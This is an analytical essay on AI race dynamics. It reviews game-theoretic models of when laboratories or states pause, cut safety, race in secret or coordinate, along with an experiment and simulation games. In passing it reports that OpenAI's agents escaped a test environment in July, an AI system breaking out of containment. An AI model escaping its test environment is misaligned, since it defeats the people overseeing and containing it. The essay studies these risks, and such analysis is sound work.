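A side too far behind to win may have a reason to stop even if its own work adds no danger, because a leader that no longer feels pursued can slow down. A leader certain of winning gets 1 − 10q in the game above, so it gains 0.1 for each percentage point of risk it removes by waiting. If waiting had no other downside, even the confident actor would gain by waiting until q had fallen from 5% to 3%, so this can work even when neither side fears the technology.

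The conditions are demanding, however. The laggard must have no prospect of catching up, even if the leader takes some care. It must gain nothing worthwhile from finishing second, and must prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. The leader must be able to tell if the laggard starts again, and then restart in time to stay ahead. There must also be no new method that might let the laggard overtake the leader.

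This seems to contradict the world that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The two cases differ in who moves first and what the other side can see. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the harm from losing control is half the value of a safe win. Under their formulas, if both sides choose at the same time, both race and the laggard's payoff is about 0.01. If the laggard visibly pauses first, the leader's best reply is to pause too, and the laggard gets 0.10. But once the leader has paused, the laggard could get about 0.26 by secretly racing again, so its pause helps only if the leader can check that it lasts.

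Chinese laboratories are some months behind, and with luck one of them could catch up. A second-best superintelligence might be worth having if progress is gradual and defence is easier than attack. A laggard may also think its rival so evil that it would rather risk the disaster. It is not safe for the leader to race further ahead in the hope of making the laggard stop, because if the laggard continues, both sides will have less time for safety. A pause may also make beliefs unequal. The leader might discover during it that the danger is worse than it thought, and be reluctant to resume even when the laggard, knowing less, does so.

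### Racing in secret behind a rival's pause

The confident actor's payoff is +0.50 if its rival stops and −0.45 if both race. A frightened rival will stop only if it believes the confident actor has stopped, so the ability to build in secret is worth 0.95 to the confident actor, almost as much as winning. The deceived rival expects a payoff of 0 but gets −3.4 by its own estimate.

A promise to stop is hard to believe because a confident actor could make it and go on building. A frightened actor would promise sincerely if it expected its rival to stop too. If both kinds promise equally readily, hearing the promise should not change the listener's estimate of p, so a frightened listener still does not know whether p is above 26%.

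Commercial rivals face a similar temptation. Gan points out that a rule obeyed by everyone leaves the laboratories' relative positions unchanged, so a secret advance still improves the odds for whoever makes it. In his model, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, which a firm can use to develop at full speed while its rival continues to pace itself.

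If the rival is frightened enough to stop alone, the confident actor has no reason to conceal its work. It does best to build openly, because the sooner the rival is convinced that it is building, the sooner the rival drops out. The frightened actor, however, has a reason to hide that it would stop whatever others did. If they learn this, they no longer have to stop themselves to get it to stop.

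### The most optimistic builder sets the pace

The discussion so far has assumed that one actor is confident and the other frightened. With several potential builders, chance alone makes it likely that one of them will be too confident. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether the step would do good. The member with the highest estimate acts, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high, even though the errors may cancel out on average. The same problem occurs at auctions, where it is known as the winner's curse, when the bidder who most overrates the goods buys them.

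Suppose the true q is 15%, so that building alone is worth −0.5 and nobody should do it. Each actor makes its own estimate of q, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and builds if its estimate is below 10%. A single actor makes that mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes it is 29% with two actors, about half with four, and 82% with ten. In a race the harm goes further than in the original model, because once the most optimistic actor builds, a frightened actor's best reply may be to build as well.

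Nobody in this story is reckless or greedy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the related point that even competitors who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Actual developers also stand to gain from winning, which probably lowers their estimates of the danger. But they read the same papers and test similar models, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Ten laboratories with the same blind spot are no more likely to go wrong than one, so the figures above are too high to the extent that laboratories share errors.

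Selection also affects who can build advanced AI. Bostrom and colleagues note that some agents are unable to take an action only because they had earlier judged it a bad idea and so never developed the means. The leading AI companies have lost some of their most worried people in this way, including Coxon. A vote among those companies on whether to go ahead would leave out many of the people who had already decided against it.

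A builder that knows about the curse can correct for it by asking how great the danger must be if everyone else, looking at similar evidence, is more worried than it is. In one version of the model with four agents, the best rule is for each to act only if its estimate of the step's value is at least one standard deviation of error above zero. If everybody's starting point for q were 10%, each would build only if its own estimate were below 5%. The correction requires each builder to distrust its own judgement, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the calculation in practice. They suggest that the group could vote or defer to an existing institution instead. Microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the next year. National law can restrain a country's own laboratories,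 but the same problem remains between countries, because the country most optimistic about the technology is the most likely to allow it.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress began with dissidents, and that following their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. They reply that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. The case for acting alone is weakest where nobody can undo the result, as with the rabbits a landowner released in Australia in 1859, or an AI that has escaped control.

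### Shared evidence and insincere fear

Beliefs about the danger can change. If the two actors in the first table shared their evidence and agreed on the midpoint of their estimates, 17.5%, the game would become a stag hunt and a joint stop would be an equilibrium. If they agreed on 8%, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the formerly frightened actor would break an agreement if it could. Evidence helps a joint stop only if it leaves both sides above q∗. Altman's change of tone after OpenAI's agents broke out in July suggests that a serious incident can make a confident person somewhat less confident.

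Grace thinks good information alone might be enough to stop people from building advanced AI, if it is as dangerous as the most frightened people believe. The whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty because almost nobody wants to eat it. Information alone would work if everyone came to expect that building advanced AI would almost certainly kill them. If the expected chance of death were 30%, a frightened actor would still have to worry about what its rival would do.

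The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. Real people start from different assumptions, and some disagree even about what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the arguments of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who is optimistic about AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects it to kill everyone. They disagree partly about whether arguments for extinction can be tested at all, and a new experiment may do little to settle a dispute like that.

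People can also misrepresent what they believe. A confident actor that wants its rival to stop has reason to sound frightened, and an actor that is behind may call for a pause because it needs time to catch up. Amodei may well have been sincere in the essay that Beijing dismissed as "fearmongering", but a confident American who wanted China to fall behind could have written much the same thing. Beijing would learn more from a sacrifice that only a frightened actor would make.

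## How competition cuts safety, and what knowing a rival's strength changes

Most developers of advanced AI have already decided to build it, but they still have to decide how much testing and safeguarding to do along the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence so far about how well these work in the long run.

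### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this pressure. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could build AI if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. One unit of capability is therefore the speed a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete ones.

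A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. In terms of the earlier games, e is (W + L)/(W + D). With W = 1, L = 1 and D = 9, e is 0.2. If defeat is five times as bad, so that L = 5, e is 0.6.

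Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also about what winning would then be worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stays behind as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e)s, which means that s is at most Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

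s = min(1, Δ/e).

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and therefore an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 gives full safety.

| Leader's safety | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.1** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Lead of 0.25** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Lead of 0.5** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In Amodei's view, the democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. In this model, that is true only when e = 1. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader gives up 0.2 of its speed, which is twice its lead. The follower still doesn't overtake, because overtaking would require it to be so reckless that it prefers to lose.

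That result depends on the assumption that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If instead even the most careless team has only a 20% chance of causing one, then with e = 0.5 the follower will keep giving up safety to take the lead until it has none left. The leader can then keep a level of safety equal to its lead, as Amodei supposes, but no higher. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 18%, barely below the 20% it would be if nobody took precautions. So competition may remove nearly all the safeguards from a technology that people consider only moderately dangerous.

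### Enmity and the number of teams

In the model, less enmity always means more safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds another approach, in which every firm pledges to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the firms pledge half the prize, and think of the donated half as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect on safety as enmity of about 0.28, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm rich and powerful enough to owe the money might also be able to avoid paying it.

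More teams usually raise the chance of disaster. If capabilities are public and spread evenly between 0 and 2, going from two teams to five narrows the average gap between the best two from 0.67 to 0.33. With e = 0.5, the average chance of disaster rises from 23% to 45%. An exception arises when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With capabilities spread between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

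In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds a broader exception. In the model, competitors keep increasing an unsafe activity, and all of them perish if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. All choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and whether a given level is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the others also match the most reckless player rather than only suffering the consequences of its actions.

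### Racing for a prize with negative value

A year later, Polborn co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which more competitors do increase the danger. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

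In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it when the number of firms is below a critical market size, but above that size the expected value is negative and firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), is that staying out gives no protection, which is also why the frightened actor builds when its rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss.

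Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. When the number is below the critical size, richer firms are safer, presumably because each has a future worth protecting and can fund safety as well as speed. Above that size, extra resources make a disaster more likely. If there are only a few developers, a limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

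Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine mergers, regulation of resources, ways for a firm to commit itself to caution, and a cautious public project. Each of these policies helps under some conditions. A firm that can convincingly commit itself to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect on private firms. Mergers are harder to apply to the present contest because the US government can't merge American laboratories with DeepSeek. It could in principle allow American laboratories to merge with each other, though that would concentrate a great deal of power in one company.

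The paper also gives a reason why executives who are racing might sincerely ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a firm may want it out of self-interest, which makes such requests more believable but less admirable than they may look. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment instead. It argues that survivable and fatal accidents have the same cause, and that a developer can't tell in advance which it will get. Fear of paying for a survivable accident would therefore also deter fatal ones, even though a fatal one would leave nobody to sue.

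### Ord's case against a race to the bottom

In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, because other options would be better for everyone involved. For example, the companies could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on just one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

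The gains from a lottery would be large. When two teams of equal capability race with e = 0.5, the safety level falls to 0 and both get nothing. If they draw lots and the winner builds alone with full safety, each can expect 0.75. After the draw, however, the loser has a reason to cheat. It gets 0.5 if it keeps its word. If it secretly starts again while the winner is still taking full precautions, it can win with only slightly less care and get nearly 1. A lottery therefore needs some way to make sure that the loser has stopped.

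Publishing safety research looks more practical. If the research halves how much precautions slow a company down, a lead of 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 0.2 did before, and the leader's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Publishing also helps the company's rivals, but in this model everyone benefits, because the winner's precautions protect them all.

The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts from the plausible idea that a person might prefer an enemy's victory to an accident by either side. Such a person might not want to give up any safety for speed. The model gives this result for some values. With e = 0.2 and two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both take full precautions as long as capabilities range over at least 0.4.

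Ord shows that competitors would have strong reasons to bargain as safety falls, and they might have time to do so. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching the equilibrium gradually, as each cuts its safety in response to the others. But an outcome that is bad for everybody can still be an equilibrium. A race to the bottom seems unlikely to the extent that companies can make enforceable agreements, and in 2026 American companies are unsure whether the law allows them to try.

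### Unknown, private and public capabilities

The analysis of leaders and followers so far assumed that each knows how strong the other is. Armstrong and colleagues compare that case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows even its own, because nobody can tell how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to this last case, but it fits poorly now that companies test every new model on the same benchmarks as their rivals.

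A team that knows nothing weighs a small cut in safety, ε, as follows. It raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the highest possible capability, and winning rather than losing is worth se. But in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, it now wins with an AI that is less safe by ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that is more than 1. The formulas for all three cases give these average chances of disaster when μ is 2:

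| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's strength, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is weak has no special reason to gamble on safety. If each team knows only its own strength, a weak team gambles. If every team's strength is public, the leader gambles when the second team is close behind. Two competing teams are more likely to be close in strength than to both be weak, so in a two-team race public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge.

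The paper's figures do not clearly support the conclusion people usually draw from it, that openness between competitors is dangerous. Most of the increase in the chance of disaster comes from teams learning their own strength, which no policy is likely to prevent. Learning each other's strength as well adds at most nine percentage points in the table, and can reduce the danger. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own strength and 42% when both strengths are public.

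### How much a small lead matters

The follower in this model has no luck. If its score is even slightly lower than the leader's, it loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. They add *decisiveness*, which is how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Performance is again capability minus safety, and a state that is ahead by k wins with probability

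1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is decisiveness. With k = 0.1, the state in front has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and over 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Races usually become more dangerous as small leads become more decisive. A state gains little by cutting corners on safety when luck mostly determines the winner, but it may be worth giving up its last precautions if even a tiny lead is enough to win.

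Public knowledge has two opposing effects. If rivals learn that they are far apart, the follower has little reason to gamble and the leader has room to be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In their plotted example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

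As luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner, states become careful faster in a race where they know each other's strength than in one where each knows only its own. Two states that know they are level compete for every bit of performance, so both soon become more careful when performance matters less. When strength is private, the stronger state usually wins by a comfortable margin without knowing it, so a little more luck hardly changes what it has to gain from cutting corners. Weak states still take risks with safety, and the added luck means they sometimes win.

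So the two papers don't really contradict each other. Armstrong and colleagues studied the extreme case in which luck plays no part. Even then, the argument for secrecy can be weak. With the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the formulas for that case give about a 49% chance of disaster whether knowledge is private or public.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Bauschard argues that a lead may disappear with the next release, which suggests low decisiveness. But Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a race becomes more decisive as researchers grow surer of what it takes to succeed, and Amodei now expects powerful AI within a year or two. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that hype about fast progress could itself make states cut corners. That forecast now looks much less accurate than the warning. If decisiveness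 is rising, openness about capabilities could help today and do harm near the end of the race. Knowing whether a rival has slowed down is different from knowing how strong it is, and can make a joint slowdown possible.

### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with weapons and space programmes. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could because it wrongly thought it was behind. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, when it had 40 itself. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. If the Soviet Union had been open about its real strength, the race might have been less intense.

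Sputnik is the opposite case. Each side knew the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and was in no hurry. The launch in October 1957 showed that the race was close. Eisenhower then made the delayed American programme a priority, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

Decisiveness can rise during a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States was certain enough to predict accurately how long the work would take. Its spending on the bomb reached 0.4% of national income by 1944, and it went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

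These cases make the mechanisms more plausible but don't test them. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and it is often unclear how much safety anyone gave up. Building a thousand missiles was dangerous mainly because of their intended use, and there is no sign that the American satellite programme became reckless after Sputnik. More secrecy might have delayed that race, but so might a less dramatic rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

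### When the loser's carelessness counts too

Both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which simplifies the mathematics but is probably wrong for AI. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment well before anyone had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. If both states' precautions matter equally, and neither state knows its own capability, enmity of 0.9 reduces the safety both choose to 55% of what it would otherwise be. Each state's precautions slow only itself, but part of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins.

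They also consider states that dislike disaster to different degrees, and suggest that democracies may mind it more than autocracies. A state that cares about safety chooses less of it when its rival is careless than when its rival is also careful. In the previous section's terms, the confident actor's carelessness makes the frightened one less careful than it would like to be, even when both are certain to build.

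A long lead might not always make the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a bigger gap between rivals makes the race safer if enmity is low, but more dangerous if it is high. A follower that can't accept losing may take a desperate gamble because it is far behind.

### An experiment with pairs of volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put online volunteers in a simplified race and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each volunteer ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more within the round, for instance 2.4 units against 0.6 for a rival who chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had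 a 20% chance of being the last. It was fully decisive, because whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, with the prize split in a tie. It was also fully public, because both players could see each other's past choices and positions.

The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked losing everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could each expect about 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But a player who chose Unsafe just once would win the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe.

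Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. People's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and may partly reflect who took part, since 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Mutual recklessness also paid slightly better than mutual care in the 10% group.

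In analyses the researchers hadn't planned, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it, with odds about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the probability to roughly 65% to 70%. When the researchers accounted for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, the increase in the odds shrank to about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance.

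The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one full step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result only just reached significance, and only in one version of the analysis. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead had no such effect, and the estimates point slightly the other way. A simpler analysis without these distinctions also found that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though again the result was not quite significant. The data better support the claim that people copy a reckless rival than the claim that people become reckless when they fall behind.

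Even the copying may not carry over to AI companies. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so players had reason to fear a rival's speed but not its carelessness. The stakes were a few pounds, and the players were individuals without boards, regulators or safety teams. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a larger danger will by itself make competitors careful. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, even though the players' own money was at stake.

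### Role-playing the race

Simulation games are closer to real politics than the experiment, but they are much less controlled. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants explore possible futures of AI. Facilitators who had run the sessions over four years described recurring patterns: races made the simulated world less stable, avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile, and AI capabilities could change the situation very quickly.

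Such games can't show how likely any of this is. The people who write the rules decide how much a team gains by racing and how dangerous its AI will be, so a catastrophe at the end of a race may only reflect what they already believed. No comparison group played under different rules, and the evidence is largely what facilitators noticed and remembered. Participants also know that nobody will die if they lose. The games are better at revealing what a model with two players and one choice leaves out, such as a company and its own government wanting different things.

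## How rivals can slow down together, and why late detection prevents it

Most of the models so far let each competitor choose only once. A real laboratory can slow down in March and speed up again in April if its rivals have not followed. That makes slowing down less risky, and any laboratory that abandons a joint slowdown can expect its rivals to respond. But the response may come too late if nobody notices for months.

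### A race in which firms can change speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that this research can handle at a given time. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a *hazard*, λ, the rate at which disaster strikes. A hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. In this model, pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g.

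A firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Because α is larger than β, equal progress makes both firms richer. Development costs nothing, and the firms care only about future profits, which they discount at rate r. Danger is therefore their only reason to slow down.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g and their profits by (1 − g)(α − β). In return they accept the hazard. Racing together is worth more to them than pacing together if the hazard is below

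(1 − g)(α − β).

Now suppose that one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it is safe from disaster until the rival catches up. But it gives up more than before, because the rival's progress goes on eating into its profits at the full rate. The leader's profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, so slowing down pays only if the hazard is above

(1 − g)α.

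With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The next table also assumes r = 3 and a hazard that is the same everywhere above the threshold. Values are per unit of a firm's current profit.

| Hazard | Pacing together | Racing together | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both |
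| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.323 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises as the firms get further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to a weighted average of the hazard, which the paper calls the effective hazard.

When the hazard is below 0.5, threatening a race does not deter a firm from racing. The firms are in deadlock, because each can guarantee itself the value of racing by racing, and that value is higher than the value of pacing.

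Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt, like the states in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Trust. Either outcome can last, so much depends on what each firm expects its rivals to do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement on pacing, writing in a comment on its website that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is what everybody knows, and knows that everybody else knows. Each laboratory now knows that many of its rivals' employees want to be able to slow down, though the statement itself made no laboratory safer.

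The danger needed to reach even the lower cutoff can be very high. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025. If racing multiplied both firms' profits by ten in a year, pacing at half the speed would multiply them by about 3.2. Pacing would then give the firms about 32% of the profits from racing, so they would prefer to race unless the annual risk of disaster exceeded 68%. If racing raised profits by only 20% a year, the limit would be 9%. These limits are too high if pacing only postpones profits. They also leave out the harm to everyone else. If firms counted some of that harm as their own loss, they would pace at lower levels of danger.

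### Letting the follower catch up

Rivals seldom start level. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up, and the leader lets it, because a follower below the threshold adds no danger. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the threshold and the follower is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then pace, the leader's payoff is about 0.370. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the payoff is about 0.340, only slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by never slowing down. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to join in.

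This is a lot to ask politically. Amodei wants to slow development while continuing to keep advanced chips from China, so that the American lead lasts. In the model, a follower has no reason to slow down while it is behind, so an agreement that froze the lead would have to offer the follower some other incentive.

Two firms that would have paced from the start also may refuse to do so after a short race, even though neither the technology nor their preferences have changed. In this model a pause does not remove the danger at once, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety research catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms will wait for this to happen only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the threshold, a point they would reach after racing for just 0.12 units of time. Past that point they would rather keep racing permanently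 than bear the danger without growth. With a hazard of 0.6, the margin shrinks to about 0.02.

### How long a secret sprint can last

In the game so far, each firm sees the other's progress as it happens. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* then adds a lag, L, between a firm developing a model and releasing it. During the lag, the rival can't see the model, and the model neither earns profits nor poses a danger.

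Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly goes to full speed. The other goes on pacing for a time L, discovers the breach, and races from then on. By that time the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it never loses because both firms now develop at full speed. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + gβ + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term covers the time before the rival responds, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing is worth P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

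If L is zero, cheating is worth no more than an ordinary race. It becomes more valuable as L grows, until at some lag, L\*, it is worth exactly as much as pacing. Solving B(L\*) = P(0) gives

L\* = (1/a) × ln[ β(1 − g)(r − g(α − β)) / (b((1 − g)α − λ)) ].

Pacing breaks down if detection takes longer than L\*. The paper gives no numerical values for L\*, so those below are new calculations from its formulas, again with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3.

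| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing, L\* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

Detection must be faster when the firms see less danger. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is worth only 4% more than racing, so even a short head start is worth more than keeping the agreement. At 0.9, pacing is worth 16% more, and only a much longer head start would make up for the danger. Above L\*, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

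If the hazard is 1.0 or more, a firm would not want to pass the threshold even if its rival never responded, so pacing can last no matter how slow detection is. Racing is still possible, because when two level firms are both at full speed, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone while the other still sets the frontier.

L\* can be converted into months only roughly. One unit of time is the time in which a joint race multiplies profits by about 2.7. At tenfold growth a year this takes about five months, so L\* would be roughly three months at a hazard of 0.9 and two weeks at 0.6. The conversion is rough because r = 3 would then describe a firm that puts almost no value on profits a year away. If firms are more patient, with r = 2, L\* rises to 0.98 units at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.14 units at 0.6. A company about to sell shares may find patience difficult. Huamani and Chan (2026)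 report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for what might be record offerings. But OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work.

Faster safety research also helps. If its speed rises from g = 0.5 to g = 0.6, the limit L\* at a hazard of 0.6 roughly triples, from 0.09 to 0.28. At g = 0.75 there is no limit, because a firm gains so little speed by going past the threshold. Faster safety research helps less if danger builds up gradually. A firm that races only slightly faster than safety research then stays close to the threshold, where the hazard is low, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

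The assumption that unreleased models pose no danger is clearly wrong, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July showed. A laboratory that cheats therefore takes on extra risk before it earns anything from the new model, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival then bears a risk it doesn't know about. Both are reasons to monitor what a laboratory is developing as well as what it sells, and outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay in detecting cheating.

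### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops can never start again, but it keeps earning profits from the technology it has. Danger comes only from moving the frontier forward, so it ends when the last firm stops.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has an upper limit, which is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival already had. Beyond that point, the extra profit from going on alone no longer makes up for the hazard. A firm that reaches the limit knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and stop too, so it stops without needing a promise or a treaty. The argument also works with more than two firms. The last one still racing would stop, so the second-to-last can safely stop, and so on back to the first.

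The limit may not be a safe place to stop. Suppose profits have the same form as before, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows continuously at a rate of 40% per unit of time. A lone firm would stop when the hazard reached α, or 0.5, after 4.0 units of time. By then, the chance that disaster has already struck is 63%. Both firms would be better off if they stopped together when the hazard reached α − β, or 0.25. That would happen after 2.3 units, with a 31% chance of disaster along the way. But if one firm stopped at 2.3, the other would carry on alone to 4.0 and take some of the first firm's profits.

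Stopping is permanent in this model, so a firm that has stopped can't punish a rival that continues. If firms could restart, the threat of doing so could support an earlier joint stop, although Fudenberg and Koh point out that similar threats could also keep a race going past the limit. Two laboratories that kept their chips and staff during a pause might therefore hold to it better than two that had given them up.

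### Waiting for news of a stop

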